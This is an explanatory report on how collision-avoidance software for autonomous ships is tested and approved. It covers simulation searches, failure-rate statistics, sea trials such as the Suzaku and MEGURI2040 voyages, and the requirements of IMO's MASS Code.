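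*Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, by Torben and colleagues, presents a program that searches for violations using the robustness values of signal temporal logic, which measure how far a track is from breaking a formula. After each simulation, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the robustness of untried encounters and the uncertainty of each estimate. The program next runs an encounter where the estimate is low or the uncertainty is high. It stops when it finds a violation, or when the model gives enough confidence that the chosen range contains none.

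They tested the collision-avoidance system of a small, fast vessel, using formulas to check whether it kept a safe distance, completed its mission and obeyed the COLREGs. The search verified some requirements in a practical time and found violations that would have been hard to find by hand or by brute force. This verification is weaker than a mathematical proof because the Gaussian process assumes that similar encounters give similar results. A sharp threshold in the vessel's software can break that assumption, so the search could miss a narrow band of failures between two encounters with good results.

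Other methods let the search steer the other ships. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to direct two target ships towards own ship. It could give each target up to five new waypoints during an encounter, each changing the target's direction by at most 30 degrees. The network was penalised for wide misses and abrupt turns, so it learned to cause collisions with fairly smooth tracks. After 10 million training steps, which took about five days on 64 processor cores, it caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic cases it had trained on. Five repetitions of the training gave between 64 and 69 such cases.

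The system under test was simplified and had a known weakness, since it dealt with threatening ships one at a time. The score also counted collisions rather than breaches of the COLREGs. Some collisions may have been the fault of a target that chased own ship in a way no law-abiding vessel would, so someone has to check whether own ship could have prevented each one.

A search that finds no collision is also hard to interpret. In two of the cases that Sitorus and colleagues describe, the targets were too slow or too badly placed to reach own ship. In another, own ship was much faster than both targets. Two learning algorithms found no collision in that case, but a third found one by sending a target on a wide intercepting course followed by a sharp turn. A tester who had used only the first two might have listed the case as safe.

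### Adding weather, radar and the seabed

Several frameworks now simulate more of the ships' surroundings. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Texas A&M University developed with the American Bureau of Shipping. The tester sets rain, fog and sea state on scales from 0 to 10. Rain and fog weaken the simulated radar echo, which makes the measured position and speed of other ships less accurate. The planner uses depth data from the ports of Houston and Los Angeles to identify where the ship would run aground.

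The published results cover one Imazu encounter off Los Angeles, in which own ship met one ship head-on and another crossing from starboard. In ideal weather, radar errors were about 0.1 metres in position and 0.02 metres per second in speed. In severe weather, they rose to about 60 metres and 15 metres per second, which exceeded the ships' actual speed of 10 metres per second. The collision alarm then switched on and off while the other ships were still far away, and own ship turned as much as 55 degrees from its original heading, compared with 31.5 degrees in ideal weather.

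Her closest distance to the head-on ship nevertheless rose from 701 to 1,137 metres, so a test that measured only distance would have rated her performance as better in the storm. Patil and colleagues attribute the wider pass to the false alarms and warn that such turns could be dangerous in heavy traffic. Own ship stayed at least 605 metres from both targets in all five reported combinations of weather and radar. These combinations are a useful demonstration of the framework but a very small sample of the tests it can generate, since eleven settings on each of the three weather scales would turn every encounter into 1,331.

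Sitorus and colleagues' framework connects sealed software modules that exchange only their inputs and outputs, so a manufacturer can submit a collision-avoidance system for testing without revealing how it works. The tester can also swap one version of the system for another without rebuilding the rest of the simulation.

### What a run of passes proves

Suppose a vessel would fail in a fraction p of the encounters she will meet in service. A tester draws n encounters independently from that same mix, and she passes them all. The probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

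(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the tester would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Heiberg and colleagues reported 100 straight passes for each of three kinds of encounter, which is compatible with failure rates of up to 3%. If a ship had 1,000 such encounters a year, it could fail in 30 of them. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 passes without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million. A single failure in n runs raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a claim of one in 10,000 would then need about 47,000 runs.

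Simulation makes the smaller of these numbers achievable. If each encounter lasts 15 minutes, 30,000 of them amount to 7,500 hours of sailing. A simulator running at ten times real speed on 100 computers could finish them in under eight hours. Meeting the two conditions the formula depends on is the difficult part.

The test encounters must be representative, with each kind appearing as often as it will at sea. Heiberg and colleagues used slight variations on isolated encounters, so their 3% applies only to encounters like those. A Sobol sequence spreads scenes evenly across the possibilities, unlike real traffic, so passing 10,000 of them does not bound failures in service.

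Test runs must also be independent. Bonser's 240 runs contain only 80 scenarios, each repeated with three sizes of vessel, and Bonser chose the scenarios deliberately, so the runs don't justify the 1.25% bound that 240 independent runs would give. Running the same encounter twice in a simulator with no randomness adds no information.

We can also use the formula to check claims that something does not happen. None of Frey and colleagues' 76 recorded scenes with three or four ships contained conflicting duties, but even if those scenes were a fair sample, conflicting duties could still occur in up to about 4% of such meetings.

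### Why hunting for failures does not give a failure rate

Sitorus and colleagues found collisions in 68 of 100 cases in which other ships tried to hit own ship. Real ships don't usually do that, so the result does not mean that own ship would collide in 68% of real encounters. Sitorus and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. They favoured smooth tracks in their search, which makes the collisions more believable, but they did not measure how often ships follow such tracks.

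It is possible to convert search results into a rate if the tester knows how much the search favoured each kind of encounter. Every failure then counts in proportion to a weight:

weight = share of real encounters / share of test encounters

For example, suppose one kind of encounter makes up 1 in 1,000 meetings at sea, but half of the 1,000 runs in a search test it. The vessel fails 50 of those 500 runs and passes all the others, so the raw failure rate is 5%. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the 50 failures count as 0.1 of a failure in 1,000 runs, and the estimated failure rate at sea is 1 in 10,000 encounters.

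The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to get. AIS records can show how common each kind of encounter is for large ships, but not for the small craft they omit. An adaptive search also keeps changing how often it tests each kind of encounter, and may never test some kinds. If it finds no failures, the 3/n rule does not apply, because the search uses earlier results to choose each run.

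The search is still the better tool for a developer who wants to fix the software. In the example, 1,000 encounters drawn at random from real traffic would have less than a 10% chance of exposing the fault, while the search exposed it 50 times. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* (Pedersen, Glomsrud and colleagues, 2020) says an automatic tool should look for poor performance and also establish sufficient coverage. A tester who also wants a failure rate needs a separate random sample that the search has not influenced.

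### Testing again after a software update

A failure rate applies only to the software version that the tester ran. If an update changes how the vessel classifies encounters, it may fail some that it used to pass, and the earlier 30,000 passes no longer support the bound. A developer might argue that a small change, such as a new display colour, cannot affect steering, but this is much harder to argue for a learned planner, because retraining can alter its behaviour in any encounter.

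Sitorus and colleagues show how repeating an old test can mislead. They changed the collision-avoidance system to turn to port instead of starboard and ran the same trained search against it. Collisions fell from 68 to 19 in 100 cases, which could easily have been mistaken for a large improvement. After another 10 million training steps on a mixture of both versions, the search caused 55 collisions. Most of the apparent improvement had occurred because the search had learned how the old system behaved.

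Developers should replay every encounter their software has failed, since an update may bring an old failure back. But passing those encounters is weak evidence once developers have used them to correct the software. The same applies to planners that learn from their failures, such as the one in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*. If a team keeps adjusting its software until it passes a fixed set of 30,000 encounters, the 3/n rule no longer holds, because the software has been fitted to that set. Each release's claimed failure rate should come from a fresh random sample, preferably drawn by someone other than the developer.

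## What do trials with real vessels and sensors add?

A failure rate from simulation applies only if a real vessel perceives its surroundings as well as the simulated one did. Many simulators give the planner a list of nearby ships with their positions, courses and speeds, so the vessel doesn't have to detect them. Japanese assessors judge collision-avoidance software with a simulator of this kind, which assumes that "sensor data is complete and accurate" (Kokubun, 2026, *Evaluation Method for Collision and Grounding Avoidance System (Planner)*). At sea, cameras, radar and AIS receivers have to produce the list, and the planner acts on any errors in it.

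### Mistakes that perfect data hides

A vessel may detect another ship late or not at all. In the worked encounter, a 30-degree turn to starboard at 4 miles gave a CPA of 1.04 miles. If the target were instead a small boat without AIS, and the vessel's radar first detected it at 1 mile, only three and a half minutes would remain and the same turn would give a CPA of 0.26 miles. The planner's output is the same in both cases, so a simulator that supplied the target's position from the start would not show the problem.

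False detections can also make own ship break the rules, for example if she is standing on for a real vessel, as Rule 17 requires, and turns to avoid an echo from a wave. Raising the radar's sensitivity finds more small boats but also picks up more waves, so a useful trial has to count both missed vessels and false detections.

A system can also detect a ship but get her type wrong. If a trawler approaches from port and the software classifies her as an ordinary motor vessel, own ship will hold her course even though Rule 18 requires own ship to give way. A trawler's lights and shapes identify her, but a radar echo does not. The type also affects where it is safe to pass. Passing behind the other ship is usually right in a crossing, but Kokubun lists crossing directly behind a vessel that may be trawling as a failure, presumably because of the net she is towing.

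Simulated ships seldom communicate. A real officer might sound five short blasts, use the radio to propose how to pass, or turn early because the autonomous vessel's movements look odd. At sea, waves also roll the vessel, shake its cameras and change how quickly it turns.

Detection is hard to measure in ordinary traffic because someone has to know what was there. Rolls-Royce (2018) used the *Sunflower Gold*, a 165-metre ferry that passes through Japanese straits crowded with fishing nets and small boats, to test a system that helps officers see at night. One of the company's managers said the system detected "all potential navigational obstacles". Checking this would take a count of false alarms and an independent list of every boat and net near the ferry, since the ferry's own records would not show an unlit boat that both the system and the crew missed.

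Methods for testing perception are still under development. Marine Link's *DSTA, Korean Register Advance Verification and Validation for Autonomous Maritime Systems* (2026) reports that Singapore's defence technology agency and a Korean classification society agreed in January 2026 to write a framework for unmanned vessels.

### Bridge simulators and the MAXCMAS project

Testers usually approach real conditions in steps, replacing one simulated part at a time. A bridge simulator, a full-size mock-up of a ship's bridge with working instruments and a projected view, adds people to the test. Several bridge simulators can share the same simulated sea.

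MAXCMAS, short for "machine executable collision regulations for marine autonomous systems", was an early civilian project to use one. It ran in Britain from mid-2015 to the end of 2017 on a budget of £1.27 million. Rolls-Royce led it, working with the boat builder Atlas Elektronik UK, the classification society Lloyd's Register, Queen's University Belfast and Warsash Maritime Academy. *MAXCMAS Project* (Mediavilla Varas, Hirdaris and colleagues, 2017) describes the set-up and the first results.

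The team installed its software on one of Warsash's six linked bridges, where it could meet ships steered by people on other bridges, ships controlled by an instructor, and ships on fixed routes. The planned scenarios had five levels of difficulty, ending with good seamanship and failing sensors. The first, basic set consisted of 36 trials, each against one target controlled by an instructor. They covered head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters in which the target might hold its course, turn to either side or break the rules. The software first received exact positions, and later positions that the team had deliberately made less accurate.

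Assessors judged whether the system noticed the target, chose the right rule, acted early and substantially, and returned to its route. They combined these judgments with a weighted score based on CPA, TCPA and the track. A fault counted as a failure only if it persisted in later trials. That makes sense while a product is in development, but it is more lenient than an examination.

The software responded correctly when the target stood on or gave way as required. After the first trials, the team changed the software to distinguish targets that follow the rules from those that do not, and it then met the criteria against rule-breaking ships as well. The trials thus helped improve the software, but these later passes are weaker evidence than passes in new encounters would be.

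The planner was also partly random. It always assessed the risk and chose the rule in the same way, but it searched for a route with a "swarm" of candidate solutions and could produce different routes from identical inputs. Passing a scenario once therefore does not guarantee passing it again. Mediavilla Varas and colleagues discuss adding a conventional program, which engineers could check against existing software standards, to keep the planner within fixed limits.

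The paper was written before the sea trials took place. The plan was to test ARCIMS, an unmanned naval boat designed mainly for mine clearance, in six types of one-on-one encounter. The boat would first avoid a virtual target that it "detected" perfectly, then a channel marker and an inflatable boat fitted with a radar reflector. The reflector would make the inflatable much easier to detect, so these trials would test manoeuvring more than the detection of small craft.

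Rolls-Royce's publicity went well beyond the published results. In announcing the project's success, Rolls-Royce (2018) called the system's collision avoidance "indistinguishable from good seafarer behaviour", on the grounds that Warsash instructors had assessed it as they would a person. To support that claim, instructors would have to grade human and machine runs without knowing which was which, and neither the technical paper nor the announcement describes such a test. The Maritime Executive's *Autonomous Ships Can Use COLREGs Effectively* also reports that the sea trials succeeded, and quotes an Atlas Elektronik manager who said the boat could respond when a give-way vessel failed to act. That would be an important result because it concerns the later stages of Rule 17, but the article doesn't report passing distances or the number of encounters and failures, so readers cannot tell how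 often the boat responded correctly.

### A real boat and a simulated ship

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the vessel's actual control equipment to a simulated ship and simulated sensors. This can expose late messages, incompatible data formats or an overloaded processor while the vessel is still in the yard. Japan's inspection procedure has a comparable stage, in which inspectors check each piece of equipment, and how the pieces work together, before installation (Midorikawa, 2026, *Outline of the survey method for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*). The classification society ClassNK also sends a surveyor to factory and onboard tests (Yamada, 2026, *Overview of Inspections Conducted by ClassNK in the MEGURI2040*).

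Mixed-reality testing puts a real vessel on the water and simulates only the ships it meets. The vessel's turning and drifting are therefore real, but a collision with a simulated ship harms nobody. Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel point out in *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels* that testers using two real vessels may have to stop a dangerous encounter early, and then cannot be sure how it would have ended.

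The three researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, tested a "market-ready" steering system with a collision-avoidance function. They knew the system's inputs and outputs, but not how it worked. They installed it on their test boat, *Sally*. The boat's real position, heading, course and speed continuously updated its digital copy in a traffic simulator. The simulator calculated the target ship's position relative to the copy and sent the steering system matching radar tracks and AIS messages.

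The link had to be fast enough for both vessels to react to each other. *Sally*'s data reached the simulator in an average of 273 milliseconds, during which a boat at 10 knots moves about 1.4 metres. The gap between *Sally*'s real position and the copy's averaged 34 centimetres and was under 2.4 metres 95% of the time. Errors of this size matter only if the vessels pass within a few metres of each other.

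All three scenarios started with the boat and the target meeting head-on, so the rules required an obvious turn to starboard from both.

| Scenario | Could *Sally*'s system see the target? | Did the target avoid *Sally*? | What *Sally* did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Followed her route, as intended |
| 2 | Yes | No | Turned away, turned back too soon, then made a full circle |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Switched repeatedly between avoiding and returning, and made two full circles |

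In the third scenario, the target turned correctly to starboard, which should have made the encounter easier. But *Sally* headed back to her route before the ships had passed, creating a new head-on encounter, and the target had to manoeuvre again. Piotrowski and colleagues concluded that the system did not follow the COLREGs. They also had to end the second scenario early because *Sally* was approaching port structures that her system was not designed to avoid.

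The recorded tracks are better evidence than the published rates of turn. The chart clearly shows the circles, but the published rates reach almost 350 degrees per second. No boat could spin nearly once a second, so there is probably an error in the units or the calculation.

These are a handful of runs of one product in one kind of encounter. The researchers did not repeat them entirely in simulation, so it is unclear whether the real hull contributed to the indecision or an ordinary simulator would have exposed it too. Even so, the result is worrying for a product close to sale, since meeting one well-behaved ship head-on is about the simplest test possible. The method also did not test perception, because *Sally*'s system received finished radar tracks and never had to pick the target out from waves, rain or the shore.

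### Staged encounters at sea

A trial with two real vessels can test everything from the radar antenna to the rudder. The Asia Business Daily's *Mokpo National Maritime University Achieves 'World's First' Success* describes a 2021 Korean trial in which the university and the shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries sent two autonomous ships towards each other at up to 14 knots. The ships met head-on and passed with a CPA of 1 nautical mile, and they changed course and speed in crossing encounters. One mile is half the Nautical Institute's guideline for the open sea, but it is a comfortable margin for a trial.

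Staged encounters are easy to check because the testers know where both ships are and which rule applies. They also leave out much of the difficulty of real encounters, because the meeting is planned and neither ship is, for example, a fishing boat with a tired skipper and no AIS. Safety limits how close testers can let the ships come, and each run takes time, fuel and clear water. A few staged encounters can show whether the simulator correctly predicted the ship's turns and detection ranges. If it did, the thousands of simulated runs become more credible.

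The following year, Samsung tested its system on a 950-kilometre voyage from Mokpo to the islets of Dokdo. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Heavy, First Success in Autonomous Navigation Collision Avoidance Demonstration* reports that the system handled ships approaching from ahead and from starboard at the same time, and calculated a new avoidance route every five seconds. Such encounters are valuable because nobody arranged them, but testers cannot produce more of them on demand.

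### What commercial voyages have recorded

Commercial ships meet real traffic every day, but their operators have published very little about individual encounters. The fullest figures date from 2022 and come from the *Suzaku*, a 95-metre Japanese container ship. The DFFAS Consortium's *無人運航船の実運用を模擬した実証実験実施* (2022) describes the ship's route from Tokyo to Ise Bay and back, and Marine Link reports how much of the voyage the software handled. More recent trials involve larger ships and regular services, but the published accounts are less detailed. These trials include a Pacific crossing, described in Samsung Heavy Industries' *AI Autonomous Navigation Technology Developed by SHI Successfully Crosses the Pacific* (2025), and trials of four ships in Japan's MEGURI2040 programme, described in The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels*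 (2026).

| Trial | Distance or time | Encounters | Human intervention | Who judged compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Suzaku*, 2022 | 790 km in 40 hours | 107 avoidance manoeuvres on the outward leg | Software in control 99% of the time | Nobody named in the consortium's release |
| Pacific crossing, 2025 | About 10,000 km in 13 days | None reported | None in adjusting to the weather | Nobody; the trial concerned speed and fuel |
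| Four MEGURI2040 ships, 2025–26 | No total published | None published | None published | Nautical experts in simulation, then ministry inspectors at sea |

The *Suzaku* went through Tokyo Bay, where about 500 ships pass each day. The trial was demanding, as she made an avoidance manoeuvre about every 2 nautical miles on the outward leg. But one encounter can take several manoeuvres, and a count of manoeuvres does not show whether each was early, large enough or necessary. The software was not in control for 1% of the time, or 24 minutes, which is long enough to cover the whole of the voyage's hardest encounter. The consortium's release mentions a shore centre that could steer the ship remotely in an emergency, but does not explain when or why people took over.

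Samsung's Pacific crossing was much longer but provides almost no evidence about compliance with the COLREGs. A 15,000-container ship belonging to the Taiwanese company Evergreen sailed from Oakland to Kaohsiung while the software adjusted her to the weather and kept her on schedule. The software issued 104 "optimal navigation guidance actions". Its three-hourly weather analysis would produce exactly 104 updates in 13 days, so the figure probably counts routine updates. The software also made 224 automatic control manoeuvres, but Samsung did not link any of them to another ship.

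Other Korean systems are in wider use. Avikus, a subsidiary of the shipbuilder HD Hyundai, has taken more than 500 orders for HiNAS Control, which can steer a ship to avoid collisions. DNV examined it for over three years before approving it, but the company's announcement includes no figures on encounters or interventions. A government-backed project put another system on the container ship *POS Singapore*. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the ship would spend a year sailing between Korea and South-East Asia to test navigation, engine automation and cybersecurity. A year on such a route should produce far more varied encounters than one ocean crossing, so a published log of them would be valuable.

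The four MEGURI2040 ships are the strongest recent example of regular service: a passenger ferry in the Seto Inland Sea, two coastal container ships, and the *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, a vehicle and cargo carrier on a 1,600-kilometre round trip through fog and fishing fleets. The ferry, *Olympia Dream Seto*, made demonstration sailings from June 2025 until its certification that December, according to Baird Maritime's *Autonomous navigation system retrofit completed on Japanese ferry*. All four ships passed the government's inspection by the end of March 2026.

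Most of the public detail about how they were judged concerns simulation. The 84 basic scenarios included 17 meetings with one ship and 67 with two. Further scenarios covered local waters, past accidents and practical problems, such as a target that moves unexpectedly or a planner that cannot find a way out. Experienced captains and other nautical experts reviewed animations and 13 measures of each run, and used a bridge simulator when they were unsure. They failed a planner for breaking the regulations or for unacceptably dangerous manoeuvres, such as trying to pass between two oncoming ships. Kokubun lists eight evaluations across the four ships, all passes. The experts did not always agree, and developers asked the organisers to avoid conflicting opinions on the same result.

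For the sea stage, inspectors surveyed the systems in the waters where the ships would operate. Neither Midorikawa nor Yamada gives a minimum number of encounters for this stage or a permitted rate of human intervention. The ministry plans to analyse data from the four ships, which could eventually provide both figures.

### Why interventions need explaining

In NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026), the programme's director, Satoru Kuwahara, says that the bridge can be empty but people remain on the ship. The design lets them step in when traffic is heavy and the risk of collision is much higher, or when the system becomes unstable. This is a sensible precaution for passengers and cargo, but if the crew take over in the most difficult encounters, the software's record will contain mostly easy ones.

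Suppose a ship's crew take over from the software in 20 of 1,000 encounters, and the software handles the other 980 without a fault. A cautious officer may have taken over unnecessarily all 20 times, or the crew may have prevented 20 collisions. The failure rate of the software alone could therefore be anywhere from zero to 2%, and more sailing under the same arrangement would not resolve that uncertainty.

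Investigators could narrow the range by replaying each takeover in a simulator with the software left in control. They would need the sensor data from before the takeover, the software's intended route and the officer's reason for acting. The percentage of time under automatic control includes none of this information, and it also rises as the vessel covers miles with no other vessels nearby.

### Miles in quiet water

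The 3/n rule from the simulated tests depends on the number of relevant encounters, not on distance. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves an unlit fishing boat without AIS. If each of the *Suzaku*'s 107 manoeuvres was a separate encounter, the chance of meeting at least one such boat on the outward leg was about 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that a ship fails in at most a tenth of such encounters would take about 30 of them without a failure, or roughly 30,000 encounters of all kinds. At the *Suzaku*'s rate of encounters, that would mean sailing about 111,000 kilometres, or nearly eight months without stopping.

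The distance is much greater in quiet water. If a ship on the open ocean met another every 200 kilometres, it would have to travel 6 million kilometres to have 30,000 encounters, the equivalent of 600 crossings like Samsung's. The software would almost certainly change before the ship finished. Testers can get the same 30 meetings much sooner by staging them with a small boat at night, provided they vary the approach, the weather and the boat. Ordinary voyages are better for finding problems that nobody thought to stage and for learning how common each kind of encounter is.

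Shipowners still have good reasons to start in quiet water. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS, 2026) has agreed with Avikus and two other companies to study leaving the bridge of a very large ore carrier unmanned, but only on deep-sea stretches and under set conditions. If something goes wrong there, the crew will usually have more time and room to respond. But years of trouble-free ocean passages would not justify leaving the bridge empty in the Straits of Malacca and Singapore, where the ship would face kinds of encounters it had rarely met before.

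## What must a commercial autonomous ship show before it is approved?

A ship's flag administration, the government authority of the state where it is registered, decides whether the ship may sail with software in control. For cargo ships, the administration can now use IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which the Maritime Safety Committee adopted in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). Under the Code, an autonomous ship should comply with the COLREGs, but the applicant and the administration have to agree on what counts as proof.

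### From a treaty review to a voluntary code

The committee began with a scoping exercise, in which it reviewed its treaties, including the COLREGs, for provisions that would not work for ships with few or no people aboard. The review used four degrees of autonomy, from a crewed ship with automated decision support to a ship whose software makes all the decisions. IMO reported in 2021 that the committee had concluded the best way forward was probably a single goal-based instrument for all four degrees. A goal-based instrument sets out the result a ship must achieve and lets the designer choose the means. The Code that followed five years later refers to the COLREGs without adapting them for machines.

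The Code applies to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, if the administration considers the existing rules "impracticable or insufficient" for their autonomous or remote functions. In practice, this means cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. The resolution invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. It excludes high-speed cargo craft and warships. A ship with a full crew aboard can still be a MASS, because the Code applies to each autonomous function separately.

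The Code's scope excludes the four Japanese ships in the MEGURI2040 programme, because all four sail on domestic routes and one is a passenger ferry. Their approvals, the most thoroughly documented so far, came from a national scheme.

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is not mandatory, and its provisions use "should" where a binding text would use "shall". IMO (2026) presents the voluntary period as a chance for member states to test the Code. A flag state may let an owner operate a ship without a MASS certificate, but the ship must still obey the COLREGs, which bind it through national law whether or not it follows the Code.

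### A human master, aboard or ashore

Section 8.7 calls for "a human master responsible for a MASS, regardless of the mode of operation", with the means to intervene when necessary. The master may work from a remote operations centre on shore, but must be on the ship if anyone else is aboard. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time.

This means a person is always answerable for the ship under Rule 2, though that person may not always be able to prevent a collision. Crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take over. Rule 8 also uses the phrase "ample time", which testers struggle to turn into a number, and the Code doesn't give one either.

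In the earlier example, where own ship's radar first detected a small boat at 1 mile, the master would have about three and a half minutes to understand the encounter, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out. Section 16.5 requires an override that is simple to operate, independent of the system it controls and immediate. Using the override would therefore take little of that time, and the master would spend most of it working out what was happening.

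The problem grows if one person watches several ships. When a centre whose operators are approved to control one ship adds a second, the Code advises that the administration may need to review its approval. There is no fixed limit on the number of ships.

### Three requirements for avoiding collisions

Section 16.2 contains the main duty. A MASS should "comply with all relevant requirements for safety of navigation in SOLAS", with the additions in that chapter, and with the COLREGs. Section 16.4.3 applies when software or a remote operator handles collision avoidance, and calls for "a means to take action in accordance with COLREG to prevent collisions". Three "expected performances" explain what this involves:

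1. Decisions to change course or speed should be "both timely and in accordance with safe operating limits".
2. Any avoiding action should follow from an assessment of the risk and of what is necessary to avoid it.
3. The action should not create "another situation which presents intolerable risk" to the ship, other ships or the marine environment.

None of the three specifies a distance, a time, an angle or a failure rate. "Timely" is as open to interpretation as the "early" action in Rule 16. Intolerable risk is defined as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which does not help.

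The three performances also omit most of what the steering rules require. In the worked encounter, a 30-degree turn to port gives own ship the same CPA as a turn to starboard but takes her across the target's bow. This decision breaches Rule 15 even though it is timely, could follow from a proper risk assessment, and arguably creates no intolerable risk. A stand-on vessel that turned away in the first minute would break Rule 17 but could also satisfy all three performances.

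If a ship meets all the expected performances under a requirement, the Code treats that requirement as met. An assessor who used the three expected performances as a checklist could therefore approve a planner that turns the wrong way. The general duty in section 16.2 covers the omission, but only if the assessor tests that duty separately, rule by rule. An administration may also agree to waive chapters of this part of the Code for a particular ship, but it cannot waive the treaty in the same way.

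### The operational envelope

A ship is approved to operate within an operational envelope that defines its capabilities and limits, including the area, weather, traffic and division of work between people and software. The applicant therefore does not have to show that the ship can steer itself everywhere. Each system also has its own limits, called its operational design domain.

Suppose an owner declares that a ship will steer herself only when visibility exceeds 3 miles and no more than five other ships are within 6 miles. If one of her two radars fails but she can still operate safely inside this envelope, she is in a "degraded state" and may continue. If fog cuts visibility to 3 miles or less, she has left the envelope and should enter a predefined "fallback state", such as slowing down and calling the master. A contingency plan covers the case where the fallback fails.

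The 6-mile radius in this example comes from IMO guidance on describing the envelope, which suggests a limit of "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles". The applicant has to propose a value for X.

A narrow envelope makes the evidence easier to gather. The 3/n rule requires a representative sample of encounters, which is much easier to assemble for a single ocean route in daylight than for every sea in every season. A ship with that envelope would also need no evidence from the Straits of Malacca and Singapore, because it could not steer itself there.

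However, the ship has to detect when it leaves the envelope. A count of the vessels within 6 miles will miss wooden fishing boats that carry no AIS and give a weak radar echo, so the software may classify traffic as light when it is not. Under the Code, each system should detect whether it is within its limits, but the Code does not specify how reliably.

A fallback can also conflict with the COLREGs. If a sixth vessel comes within range while own ship is standing on for another, the planned fallback may be to slow down, but Rule 17 requires own ship to keep its speed. Rule 2 permits a departure only when necessary to avoid immediate danger, and one more ship 6 miles away is hardly an immediate danger. Under Section 8.4, fallbacks should avoid harm to other ships, but the section does not mention the COLREGs. Testers should therefore trigger fallbacks during encounters as well as in empty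 water.

### Agreeing what counts as a pass

Chapter 6 and annex 1 divide approval into five steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The steps may overlap, and the flag administration may accept a different process.

The applicant first submits an outline risk assessment and a concept of operations, which describes the ship and how the owner will use it. The applicant also drafts an "approval basis", which records the requirements the ship must meet. Both sides expect to revise this draft heavily.

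The second step matters most for the COLREGs. The applicant produces a full risk assessment, a summary of which tasks people and software will perform, and a list of any departures from existing regulations. By the end, the design should be clear enough to set performance criteria that can be tested. Section 6.2 sets the general standard as the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", which makes the performance of human crews part of the benchmark. The applicant and the administration then agree on specific criteria and a plan for assessing them. Any minimum passing distance or maximum failure rate required for approval would first appear at this stage.

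Two administrations could easily settle on different figures. Suppose one accepts a CPA of 1 mile in the open sea and another requires 2 miles. The 30-degree turn in the worked encounter, with a CPA of 1.04 miles, would satisfy the first but not the second. Each could sincerely maintain that its figure reflects how a conventional ship behaves. If the owner moved the ship from the first flag to the second, the ship's certificate would lapse, and the new administration would have to assess the ship from the beginning.

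### The test plan

The second step ends with a verification and validation plan, which the administration must approve. The plan should take account of high-risk functions, the limits of the system, cybersecurity, faults, fallback states and "incorrect and unexpected inputs". It should also ensure that the tests create no new hazards. Collision avoidance is bound to be among the high-risk functions, but the list includes no particular encounters. An applicant could propose 20 scenarios or 20,000, and the administration would have to judge whether they were enough.

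The third step is testing. The Code recommends simulations or model tests before the real ship sails, and section 9.12 includes "detailed simulation" in its outline of the testing process. A later provision refers to simulation results only "if applicable", so an administration could probably accept a project with very little simulation. The Code is firmer about full-scale testing, which simulation "should not replace".

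This rule is sensible, given that the test boat *Sally* made full circles in simple head-on encounters. But the Code does not specify how much full-scale testing is needed or which encounters it should include, so a ship could complete a trial voyage without having to stand on for a vessel that fails to give way.

Even a modest statistical target would require planning. By the 3/n rule, showing that a ship fails in no more than 1% of encounters takes about 300 representative encounters without a failure. If each of the *Suzaku*'s avoidance manoeuvres counts as an encounter, a ship in similar traffic would have 300 in about 1,100 kilometres, or 56 hours. That is practical, but a limit of one in 10,000 would take 100 times as long, so an administration will have to rely mainly on simulation for rare failures.

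Remote operators should take part in validation under realistic conditions before the ship is certified. The ship's safety case may assume that they will step in, and testing the software alone would not show whether they can do so in time.

### Sailing on a provisional certificate

A ship cannot complete full-scale tests without going to sea, so the Code provides for provisional certificates. The administration may issue one once the applicant has tested the individual systems, any simulation results have been accepted and the design documents are up to date. The certificate is valid only for a stated period and area. During the tests, the ship should have more protection than the final design provides, which might mean a crew on the bridge of a ship that will later sail without one.

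IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records the view that it was unclear whether the flag state or the coastal state in whose waters the test takes place should issue these certificates. The adopted text gives the task to "the Administration", which in SOLAS means the government of the flag state. The provisions on provisional certificates do not mention the coastal state. One delegation reserved its right to regulate the entry of such ships into its waters, so an owner would be wise to ask another country before testing near its coast.

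For final approval, the applicant submits the test reports, links each one to the plan, and explains why the ship is as safe as the rules require. A surveyor then inspects and tests the ship's autonomous functions and its connections to the shore. The resulting MASS Safety Certificate comes with a record of the ship's limits, fallback states and approved remote centres. A port inspector or an insurer could learn from this record where the ship may steer itself. The standard form has no space for how many encounters the ship was tested in or how many it failed.

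### Logs and software updates

Under section 9.10, the ship should store enough data to reconstruct everything it did, including automated decisions, and the owner should give that data to the administration and accident investigators on request. Investigators could then replay human takeovers, which published accounts of sea trials do not explain.

Operational records must be stored for at least 30 days. Surveyors are supposed to look at them during annual and intermediate surveys, but if an owner keeps only the minimum, an annual survey will cover about 8% of the year. A near miss in March would be gone from the log by a June inspection unless somebody had reported it. An administration that wanted to measure a ship's failure rate in service would have to require longer storage as a condition of approval.

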